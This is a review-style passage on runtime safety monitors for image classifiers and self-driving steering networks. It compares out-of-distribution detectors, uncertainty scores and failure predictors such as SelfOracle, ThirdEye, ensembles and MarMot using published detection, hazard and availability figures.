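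An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened small photographs from CIFAR-10 in steps. At the strongest setting, the network classified only 38% of them correctly, but it still recognised one heavily brightened cat. The same network classified an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship. That photograph came from the ordinary test set, so a supervisor that only detects unfamiliar inputs has no basis for rejecting it. If the network is also confident in its answer, an uncertainty score will miss the error too.

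An ambiguous input has no single right answer. If an image could be a 7 or a 0, it is partly luck whether the network's choice matches the label.

A wrong output may also harm nobody. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the sidewalk. They also point out that misreading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is less serious than misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. An ordinary detection rate counts both mistakes equally.

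Developers can use test results to work out which operating conditions are likely to lead to harm. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) learn readable rules that link weather, scene and time of day to a network's errors. They then look for conditions in which the network may still make errors, but those errors lead to hazards no more often than a chosen limit.

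### Why unfamiliarity is a poor stand-in for error

Many researchers test supervisors by mixing ordinary test images with images from another source and measuring how well a score separates the two. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test. They call the set of inputs that a network answers correctly its model scope:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. An ideal supervisor accepts every input in the model scope and rejects all others. The scope is specific to one network, so retraining changes it, but whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the training data.

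They argue, in part, that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. As they brightened the photographs, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and nothing marks the step at which the images left the original distribution. A model scope avoids this difficulty because a developer with labelled data can check whether each answer is right.

Even with an agreed boundary, a perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject some unfamiliar inputs that the network handles correctly and accept some familiar inputs that it gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on three image sets. They paired each set with nine kinds of unfamiliar input (three with unknown classes, three with changed image quality and three with adversarial attacks) and used two networks, for a total of 54 tests. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a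 perfect detector.

For images of unknown classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of wrong predictions. It raised no false alarms on these images, because any prediction for an unknown class is wrong. It did worse on changed image quality and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

These detection rates depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 6% of familiar images and every image of an unknown class. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If the deployed system receives only 100 unknown images for every 10,000 familiar ones, the same detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. The published figures are therefore probably too favourable for a system that receives mostly familiar inputs.

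The choice of test also affects which supervisor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six supervisors, including one that draws boxes around the activations of the training data. That supervisor clearly had the highest detection rate for wrong predictions, but it did not stand out when they graded the same six on finding unfamiliar images. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found a similar conflict between two ways of training a network on CIFAR-100 photographs. One made handwritten digits easier to detect as foreign images but made the softmax score worse at ranking the network's errors on ordinary photographs.

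Guérin and colleagues recommend grading supervisors on how well they detect wrong predictions, using test data that include unfamiliar inputs. They do not ask for a new kind of supervisor, since the same methods can be used to detect both unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions.

### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs anyway

The main reply is that nobody knows the right answer while the system is running. The developer can use test data to estimate the network's error rate on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, where a correct answer may be luck. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs can therefore be prudent, even if the network would have got some right. Dario and colleagues call this a precautionary principle. They accept a high rejection rate on abnormal images because such images are fairly rare in practice.

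A model cannot make correct predictions for inputs from unknown classes, and the case for rejection is strongest there. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, makes the broader claim that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. The brightened cat is a counterexample, at least if "outside" includes changes in image quality.

The case is weaker for mild changes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that users often want a network to cope with scans from another hospital, or with typed digits instead of handwritten ones, not just flag them. Training a network to be more cautious can make it worse at coping with such changes. When the researchers trained one to be uncertain about a set of unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered versions of its usual images fell by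 more than 10%.

A supervisor must also detect unfamiliar inputs, and scores taken from a classifier are often bad at this. Training only requires a network to learn features that separate its own classes, so the network may label a foreign object with confidence, like the shoe read as a 1. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, setting thresholds to accept 95% of ordinary images. With scores based on the network's output, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of the foreign images on average.

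Surprise scores can miss unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis surprise detected the dogs with a ROC area of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, because the network had not learned the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Ensembles and dropout measure disagreement among plausible versions of a network. They do not solve this problem either, because those versions agree more closely with more training data, even about classes that none of them has seen.

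Whether a score detects an unfamiliar input can depend more on which features the network uses than on how strange the input looks. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied a network that classifies skin lesions, which are mostly reddish. Some test images contained ink marks, but no training images did. Mahalanobis surprise detected red ink better than black ink, with a 31.5% higher ROC area, although black looks less like a lesion. Their explanation is that changes in ink colour move the activations in directions where the training data already vary widely, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. Most of the 40 methods they tested were worse at detecting marks that did not resemble the features the network used.

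A more accurate network is not necessarily easier to supervise. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture but different training. The networks' accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well 21 methods could detect unfamiliar images.

A supervisor can also use two scores with separate thresholds, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for likely errors, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues found that this helped considerably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but that the second score added little when they were similar.

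### Tests on ambiguous inputs

Because standard data sets contain so few ambiguous images, Weiss and colleagues generated their own. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reproduces the image from them. They trained it on two digits at a time, such as 0 and 7. The training pushed the compressed versions of the two digits into separate clusters with a gap between them, and numbers taken from the gap produced images with features of both digits. Part of the same system estimated how likely each digit was, and they kept only the test images for which the two probabilities were close.

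They also added 20,000 of these images to the training data so that the ambiguous test images would be familiar. The resulting networks gave the labelled answer for only 53% of the ambiguous digits, but that answer was among their top two predictions 98% of the time.

Weiss and colleagues then tested how well 16 supervisors could separate ordinary images from four kinds of difficult ones. The table shows the ROC areas of six supervisors on digits. The invalid inputs were pictures of clothing.

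| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| DSA | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| LSA | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The softmax score was best on ambiguous digits, while DSA, Mahalanobis surprise and the autoencoder were better on everything else. All three surprise scores were below 0.5 on ambiguous digits, so they tended to rate these images as more familiar than ordinary ones. This may be because the ambiguous training and test images came from the same generator and closely resembled each other.

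The autoencoder's perfect result on invalid inputs did not hold in the reverse case, where the network classified clothing and the invalid inputs were digits. The ROC area there was 0.49. An autoencoder that can reproduce detailed pictures of clothing can probably reproduce simple digits too. Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several different supervisors to cover all four kinds of input.

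The experiment was limited to two data sets of small grey images, and some of the generated pictures, such as a blend of a shoe and a bag, could not occur in reality. Networks trained without the ambiguous images were less uncertain about them, with an average softmax entropy of 0.73 on ambiguous digits instead of 1.22. Softmax scores may therefore work less well on an ordinary network, which has seen few ambiguous examples. The test also measured whether supervisors could find ambiguous images, not wrong answers, so a supervisor that rejected every ambiguous digit would get a perfect score even though about half of the network's answers on those digits matched the label.

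Knowing why an input is difficult can still be useful. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a network that detects cancer in ultrasound images. If the patient has a type of implant that was rare in the training data, a human expert can read the image. If the image is familiar but does not show enough to decide, the system can report a probability, and the patient can choose whether to have more tests. If the image is not an ultrasound at all, the system should refuse to answer.

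### Measuring safety and availability

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues proposed three measures that describe what a supervisor does for the system as a whole. In their simplest form, each is a share of all inputs:

- Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the supervisor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the supervisor accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the supervisor rejects.

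The form-reading machine from the first section handled 1,000 digits. Its supervisor rejected 40 wrong readings, accepted 10 wrong ones and rejected 95 right ones. The supervisor's safety gain was therefore 4%, its residual hazard 1% and its availability cost 9.5%. Safety gain plus residual hazard always equals the network's error rate, here 5%, and safety gain plus availability cost equals the share of inputs rejected, here 13.5%.

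This version treats all errors as equally harmful. The general version assigns the whole system points for safety and for progress on its task, both with and without the supervisor. Safety gain is the increase in safety when the supervisor is added, and availability cost is the loss of progress. Residual hazard is the gap in safety between the supervised system and one whose network is always right.

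Judging a supervisor by the detector's errors can give very different results from judging it by what happens to the car. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times, mostly with image faults such as smoke or sun flare. The supervisor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. It did well on the detector's errors, with a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. But it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80%. Each run ended when the car braked, so a single early false alarm eliminated all the remaining driving time.

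A false alarm can even make a system less safe. In another of their examples, a supervisor checks the spots that a network proposes for a drone's emergency landing. If the supervisor rejects a good spot and there is no other, the drone opens a parachute and comes down wherever it is.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues used the simple version of these measures to compare three kinds of monitor on the task of finding the runway in images taken during landing. The network was a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector that draws a box around each object it finds. They removed the training images outside the operating conditions and tuned the network on 6,410 of the remaining images, which together showed 22 runways.

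The test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 other runways. Dario and colleagues counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. A box was in the right place if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered, a stricter threshold than the more common 50%. By this standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

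The supervisor consisted of three monitors in series, and a rejection by any of them was final:

1. The conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against fixed limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10 degrees to either side. The specification also requires clear daylight, but the data contained no weather records to check.
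2. The input monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than nearly all the training images.
3. The network monitor reads the values in the detector's last layer before the output. Beforehand, the developers group the values from correct training detections and draw a box around each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside the boxes.

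Only the network monitor uses information from inside the detector. It is feature-based, closer to a surprise score than to an uncertainty score, and gives a yes or no instead of a number. The study therefore does not show how well softmax scores, dropout or ensembles would work on this task.

The table gives the results on the ordinary test images. Precision, in the last column, follows from the safety gain and the availability cost.

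| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Conditions and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Conditions and network | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Input and network | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
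| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors and cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5% of images. Their combined safety gain was nearly the sum of their separate gains, so they mostly caught different errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other.

The improvement looks smaller when compared with the number of rejections. All three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 40.8% of the errors. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images that the supervisor accepted, only slightly below its original 20.2%. The network monitor alone lowered the error rate to 18.1% while rejecting 10.6% of the images. A random rejection would have been correct 20.2% of the time, and the conditions and input monitors were barely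 better than that. Finding errors is not their direct purpose, but on these images they added many rejections and improved accuracy only a little.

Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so they tested only the input and network monitors. The table shows six of the 15 settings.

| Damage | Detector wrong | Residual hazard, input monitor | Availability cost, input monitor | Residual hazard, network monitor | Availability cost, network monitor |
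|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, severe | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
| Fog, severe | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Noise, mild | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Noise, severe | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The input monitor reached a residual hazard of zero in six of the 15 settings. In five of them it rejected every image, since its safety gain and availability cost add up to 100%. In the sixth, mild noise, it rejected 99.8%. Rejecting this many images is reasonable for severe noise, where the detector was wrong four times out of five. With mild noise, however, the detector was right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those. The monitor also missed most of the errors caused by medium frosted blur,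 perhaps because this blur hardly changes the four properties it measures.

The network monitor missed most errors on damaged images. Under severe noise it rejected 13.2% of the images, and only about a third of those rejections were correct, so random rejection would have done much better. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the boxes the detector draws, so it has nothing to examine when the detector misses the runway and draws no box. Dario and colleagues recommend using the input monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the network monitor to make finer distinctions among the rest.

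A monitor can also check whether the network has found the features it needs. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, split the activations of another runway network into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns correspond to runway edges and markings, others to haze or lighting. Their monitor rejects an image if too few of the relevant patterns are present, and it reached a ROC area of 0.96 on an artificial test set using only 34 patterns. They call the rejected inputs "out of model scope", but this differs from Guérin and colleagues' use of the term, because a network may find the right features and still put the runway in the wrong place.

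The main obstacle in Dario and colleagues' study is that the monitors reject many correct predictions. On ordinary images, the full supervisor discarded 39% of the detector's correct predictions. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use, and that all three kinds of monitor have this problem.

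## Predicting driving failures seconds in advance

Dario and colleagues could judge their runway detector one image at a time, because each image has a correct place for the box. A network that steers a car has no single correct answer for each image, since two good drivers may take the same bend at different angles and both stay in the lane. The failure that matters is the car leaving the road, and a supervisor helps only if it raises the alarm in time to prevent it.

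### Why single steering errors are the wrong target

Some researchers have evaluated steering supervisors on single predictions. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) used a second network to predict the steering network's error, and set five degrees as the error beyond which the driver should take over.

The size of a single steering error is a poor measure of danger. At 30 mph, front wheels that point two degrees too far left carry a typical car about a metre sideways in one second. A much larger error may do no harm if it lasts one frame and the network corrects it over the next few. Any limit on the size of single errors will therefore miss the first case or falsely flag the second.

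Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, say that nobody knows the best steering angle in a new situation, and that even someone who did could not decide beforehand how large a deviation from it counts as wrong. They therefore look at where a series of predictions takes the car. They define a misbehaviour as a failure of the whole system to meet its requirements because of the network's outputs. Jerky steering could qualify, but they study only collisions and leaving the road, which a simulator can record automatically.

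Since a misbehaviour lies in the future, an alarm has to come at the right time to be correct. The detection window is the stretch of driving before a misbehaviour in which an alarm counts as a correct prediction. The reaction period is the gap between that window and the misbehaviour, and it gives a fallback such as braking time to work. Later studies use "time to failure" for how long before the failure the window lies. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, an earlier version of the same study, give these lengths for recordings at 10 to 12 frames a second:

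| Stretch of driving | Length | What an alarm there counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Normal window | 30 frames, about 3 seconds | False alarm |
| Detection window | 30 frames, about 3 seconds | Correct prediction |
| Reaction period | 50 frames, over 4 seconds | Nothing, because it comes too late |
| Recovery after the misbehaviour | 60 frames, over 5 seconds | Nothing, because the car has just restarted |

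If the first alarm comes in the reaction period, the misbehaviour is a miss.

### How SelfOracle works

SelfOracle, the supervisor from the 2020 study, scores the camera images with an autoencoder. It works in four steps:

1. The developers record camera images in nominal conditions, here sunny weather, and train the autoencoder to reproduce them.
2. While the car drives, the autoencoder makes a copy x′ of each new image x. The score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the two.
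3. The supervisor averages the error over the last k frames, so that one odd frame does not set off an alarm.
4. It raises an alarm if the average reaches a threshold. The developers choose a false-alarm rate for nominal conditions, such as 5% or 1%, and derive the threshold from a gamma distribution that fits the nominal errors.

For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high with C colour channels, the reconstruction error is

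e = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

where the sum runs over every pixel and channel.

Suppose the error is normally 0.04, the alarm threshold is 0.06 and the supervisor averages five frames. A single frame of sun glare with an error of 0.12 raises the average only to 0.056, which doesn't trigger the alarm. If fog later thickens and the errors climb through 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, the average reaches 0.06 on the fourth frame and triggers the alarm. Without averaging, the alarm would have come two frames, or about a fifth of a second, earlier.

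SelfOracle examines only the camera image, so it can respond to a fault in the steering network only after the fault has taken the car somewhere unusual, such as the edge of the road.

### The 2020 experiment

Stocco and colleagues tested three public steering networks (NVIDIA's DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur) in the Udacity simulator, which runs on a video-game engine. They trained the networks on sunny laps of three tracks until each could drive several laps without leaving the road. They then tested each network on each track in eight conditions: sun, a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-and-night cycle with each kind of weather. This gave 72 simulations of two laps each, at up to 30 mph. The weather and light changed gradually over 60-second cycles. After a crash, the simulator put the car back on the road further along the track.

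The researchers tried several autoencoders, an LSTM (a recurrent network that predicts the current image from the previous ones), and their own version of DeepRoad, an older method that compares features of the image with those of training images. The table gives the totals that Stocco and Calzana report for the three steering networks. Precision is calculated from the runs with injected weather or darkness.

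| Score | Detection rate, 5% setting | Nominal false alarms | Precision | Detection rate, 1% setting | Nominal false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77% | 4.6% | 28% | 56% | 0.2% | 32% |
| Simple autoencoder | 72% | 5.2% | 30% | 60% | 0.2% | 34% |
| LSTM | 10% | 0% | 31% | 4% | 0% | 33% |
| DeepRoad | 33% | 5.4% | 12% | 21% | 4.0% | 11% |

With its target false-alarm rate set to 5%, the variational autoencoder detected 405 of 526 misbehaviours. Its actual false-alarm rate was close to 5% in nominal windows but 11.9% in the runs with injected conditions. Normal windows greatly outnumbered detection windows in those runs, so the supervisor raised 1,027 false alarms, and about five in seven alarms were false. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught only about 12% of the misbehaviours, so the reconstruction error was informative. Some of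 the false alarms may have been sensible warnings, since a car that stays on the road in heavy snow may have been lucky.

The introduction to the 2019 preprint pairs the 77% detection rate with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, but the preprint's results table pairs it with a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. The setting with a 1% false-alarm target detected only 56% of misbehaviours. The published version from 2020 omits the 1% claim from its introduction.

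The LSTM's performance depended heavily on the threshold. Across all possible thresholds, it separated detection windows from normal ones almost as well as the variational autoencoder, with a ROC area of 0.92 for both. But its fitted threshold, which was meant to allow 5% false alarms, was far too high. The LSTM raised no false alarms in nominal driving and missed nine in ten misbehaviours.

Both versions of the study state that SelfOracle can predict misbehaviours up to six seconds in advance. The researchers tested this by lengthening the reaction period to as many as 60 frames, and performance declined only slightly. Stocco and Calzana call this unexpected and advise caution. The injected conditions, such as snow, build up smoothly and are present for most of a run, so images from long before a misbehaviour already look abnormal. The supervisor may therefore have detected the snow rather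 than the approaching crash. Detecting snow would be enough to slow a car down, but this result would be weaker evidence that the supervisor can predict when a failure will happen.

### ThirdEye and faulty networks

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) derives its score from the steering network instead of the camera image. It computes an attention map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle, by taking the derivative of the angle with respect to each pixel. These derivatives fluctuate a lot, so ThirdEye averages the maps from 20 copies of the image, each with random noise added. In one example from normal driving, the map is bright along the edges of the lane, whereas a few seconds before a failure, much of the brightness is in the background.

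The researchers tried three ways of turning the map into a number: its average brightness, the change in brightness since the previous map, and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on nominal maps. The last two worked about equally well. In the formula for the change score, as the paper gives it, increases and decreases cancel out, so the score would be zero if brightness moved from the road to the sky without changing in total.

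The evaluation of ThirdEye on DAVE-2 used 349 failures from three sets of simulations. The first had the extreme weather and darkness of the SelfOracle study, and the second had milder rain, fog and snow. The third had sunny weather but used copies of the network made deliberately faulty by mistakes such as wrong training labels or a badly chosen learning rate. About two-thirds of the failures came from these faulty networks. The threshold was set with a target of 5% false alarms, and the detection window was one second long, placed one, two or three seconds before each failure. The table shows averages over the three positions, with ThirdEye using the change score.

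| Cause of failure | ThirdEye detection rate | ThirdEye precision | SelfOracle detection rate | SelfOracle precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and darkness | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Faulty network | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| Average | 99% | 44% | 86% | 31% |

ThirdEye's advantage in detection was largest for faulty networks, as expected for a score that uses the network itself. In one case, a faulty network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle's reached the threshold only after the car had left the track. In milder weather, SelfOracle detected slightly more failures than ThirdEye.

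### Ensembles against SelfOracle and ThirdEye

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested whether ordinary uncertainty scores would do better. The researchers used deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, scoring each image by how much the predicted steering angles varied. They reused ThirdEye's three sets of simulations and counted 265 failures in them. The supervisor compared the largest score in each window with a threshold.

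In the table, precision and the first detection rate are averages over the three sets and the three times to failure. The last column gives the computing time on a desktop processor.

| Supervisor | Precision | Detection rate | Detection rate at 1 second | Detection rate at 3 seconds | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 100% | 84% | 17.7 ms |
| 10 networks | 79% | 96% | 100% | 88% | Under 5 ms |
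| 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 100% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 98% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 94% | 64% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 93% | 82% | About 105 times as long as an ensemble |

All the supervisors detected fewer failures three seconds ahead than one second ahead. For the ensemble of 50, the drop came mostly from milder weather, where its detection rate fell from 100% to 70%. In extreme weather it still detected every failure three seconds ahead. This is consistent with the caution about SelfOracle's six-second warnings, because an early alarm is easy when conditions are bad throughout.

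An ensemble of five networks detected as many failures as an ensemble of 50. The larger ensemble's only advantage was higher precision on the extreme-weather set, at 100% compared with 42%. On the other two sets, the smaller ensemble was at least as precise.

The ensembles were fast because DAVE-2 is tiny by current standards, at about 4.7 megabytes per copy. Fifty copies needed 1.37 gigabytes of memory while running, less than the 27.6 gigabytes measured for SelfOracle. With a much larger driving network, five copies could need too much memory or computation, while an autoencoder's requirements would not change.

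The study also reversed the order of the two older methods on F₃, a combined score that gives detection more weight than precision. ThirdEye scored 85 and SelfOracle 57 in the 2022 study, but 66 and 75 in this one. ThirdEye still detected more failures overall, but with far more false alarms. One reason for the change is that Grewal and colleagues matched the window length to each simulation's frame rate, whereas the earlier study used a fixed 15 frames. They also used a 1% false-alarm setting for SelfOracle but kept 5% for ThirdEye, and such choices can evidently change which supervisor scores higher.

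### Reasons to expect worse results on the road

Grewal and colleagues tried five false-alarm settings for each method and reported the one that worked best on the test failures. They also used the test data to choose the best versions from 63 combinations of dropout settings and 30 ensembles. A developer has to make these choices before the failures happen. This probably matters less for the ensembles, which did well at all five false-alarm settings, than for dropout, which got worse at the stricter ones.

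The precision figures are harder to interpret because the paper describes them inconsistently. Its description of the measures counts false alarms only in nominal runs, but its discussion of the results describes precision as measured in anomalous conditions. If the first description is right, a false alarm in fog that the car handles safely is not counted. In the SelfOracle study, the false-alarm rate was 4.6% in nominal windows and 11.9% in the runs with injected conditions, so leaving those runs out could make a large difference to precision.

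The researchers also had only one nominal lap for each of the three sets of simulations, and they used these laps to set the thresholds. The gap between 42% and 100% precision in extreme weather may therefore come from alarms in a single sunny lap. At the same false-alarm rate, precision would be much lower in ordinary driving, because any car allowed on the road would fail far less often per mile than in this test, which had 265 failures and three sunny laps.

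The ensembles scored images from existing recordings in which other networks had driven the car. In the faulty-network set, properly trained networks therefore scored images recorded while a badly trained one was driving. A supervisor made from copies of the deployed network would share any mistakes its developers had made in training, and if the copies have the same fault, their outputs may agree.

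The results also come from one simulator and one simple task, keeping a car on a closed track at 30 mph. An earlier study in the same simulator found that three seconds of warning was enough to avoid a failure at that speed. The car travels about 40 metres in that time. At 60 mph, braking to a stop takes about twice as long and four times the distance, so the same warning may come too late.

### The same supervisors on a small rover

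In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) tested their own supervisor, MarMot, alongside SelfOracle, ensembles and dropout on a small physical rover. The rover had a top speed of about 0.4 metres per second and followed a road marked with coloured tape on an indoor floor.

MarMot changes the camera image in a way that should have a predictable effect on the steering. One version mirrors the image, which should reverse the steering angle, so a network that steers 5 degrees right on the original should steer 5 degrees left on the mirrored image. The score is the difference between the expected and actual angles, so it is 1 if the network steers 4 degrees left on the mirrored image and 7 if it steers 2 degrees right. Other versions darken or blur the image, add noise or change its contrast, none of which should affect the angle. Each version needs only one extra prediction per frame.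 A high score shows that the network is inconsistent, but a network that is wrong can still get a low score, since it may make matching mistakes on both images.

To record three kinds of failure on the rover, the researchers applied filters such as fog or noise to the camera images, changed the surroundings (for example by covering the tape, shining a torch or placing an obstacle), and used faulty networks. They also ran the supervisors on failures from ThirdEye's simulations. They set each supervisor's threshold 10% above its highest score in a sample of nominal driving. The table gives detection rates, with ranges where the rates differed between the rover's two circuits.

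| Supervisor | Rover, image filters | Rover, changed surroundings | Rover, faulty networks | Simulator, weather and darkness | Simulator, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 35–65% | 44–56% | 100% | 54% | 43% |
| MarMot, changed contrast | 4–6% | 22–33% | 77% | 17% | 88% |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 9–10% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 31–37% | 11% | 33–53% | 26% | 22% |
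| Dropout, 16 passes | 0% | 0% | 33–50% | 17% | 46% |

SelfOracle's variational autoencoder detected every weather failure in the simulator but only about one in ten of the comparable failures on the rover. Its ROC areas on the rover were between 0.26 and 0.52, no better than chance, so a badly placed threshold cannot fully explain the missed failures. The nominal images may explain part of the difference. In the simulator, they came from the autoencoder's own training data, so almost any change would stand out against them. The rover's nominal images came from circuits that were not in the training data, and the autoencoder may have reproduced even those badly. A real car also encounters scenes outside the training data whenever it drives on a new road.

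An ensemble of 10 networks detected 22% of the failures from faulty networks in Ayerdi and colleagues' study, while Grewal and colleagues' smallest ensemble detected 92% in the same simulator. Ayerdi and colleagues' stricter threshold probably accounts for some of the difference. But they also built each ensemble from networks with the same fault as the one driving the car, which is closer to what a developer with an undiscovered fault would have.

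MarMot's mirrored version was the most consistent on the rover, but it was sensitive to harmless changes. The researchers recorded laps with weaker filters, milder changes to the surroundings and less faulty networks, in which the rover stayed on its road. The mirrored version raised an alarm in 8–50% of the laps with filters, 22–44% of those with changed surroundings and 23–53% of those with faulty networks. It raised an alarm in none of the undisturbed laps on one circuit and 10% of those on the other. The variational autoencoder raised no alarms in these laps, but it had missed nearly all the failures.

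The results above count an alarm at any time before the rover left its road. When the researchers required the alarm to come one or two seconds before that point, all the supervisors became much worse at predicting failures caused by filters and changed surroundings. In those cases the rover usually left the road within about five to seven seconds of the start of the disturbance, so there was little time for a warning. Faulty networks took 20 to 40 seconds on average to fail, and MarMot's performance on them hardly changed even when the alarm had to come four seconds before the failure.

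Computing time was a problem on the rover too. Its camera took 10 images a second, so a supervisor had to finish within 100 milliseconds to keep up. The ensemble took slightly longer and dropout took 175 milliseconds, while the simple autoencoder took 11. Small ensembles had been the fastest on the desktop processor.

### Real cars and modular systems

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) used an uncertainty score to control the speed of a real racing car. They trained a network to classify the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. The car ran at the requested speed while the entropy of the prediction was below 2.2 bits, slowed in three steps above that, and cut the throttle at 2.6. The highest possible entropy for seven classes is about 2.8 bits, so the car stopped only when the prediction was spread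 almost evenly across the classes.

On an ordinary lap, the car kept its speed on straights and gentle curves, and slowed in tighter or more ambiguous sections, sometimes almost to a stop. On a course with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed far more often. This shows that a score can be computed fast enough to control a real vehicle. But Manchingal and colleagues report only speed traces, not how many failures the slowdowns prevented or how many slowdowns were unnecessary, so their results cannot be compared with the detection rates from the simulator. The near-stops on an ordinary lap suggest that false alarms would be a concern.

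Another approach is to forecast where the car will go. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compute possible future states of a simulated car to find near misses, then vary the scenario around each one to see whether a failure results. Their tool, Foresee, exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and was 1.42 times as fast. Foresee is for testing before deployment. A live version would have to estimate the positions of the car and its surroundings, which a simulator supplies exactly.

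Foresee also works on modular driving systems, which use separate components to detect objects, predict their movements, plan a route and control the car. The studies of SelfOracle, ThirdEye and ensembles covered only networks that compute a steering angle directly from a camera image. In a modular system, an uncertain detection may not matter if the planner leaves enough room, and several components that each seem to be working normally can together cause a failure.

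*EvoEye* (2026) describes a supervisor for such systems. The supervisor uses signals from several components over the last L time steps to predict whether the whole system will fail. Its developers improve it by searching for simulated scenarios in which its predictions are wrong. Each simulation takes a lot of computation, and a search that keeps returning to known weaknesses can miss others, so the method also has to explore different kinds of scenario.

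## Choosing the threshold

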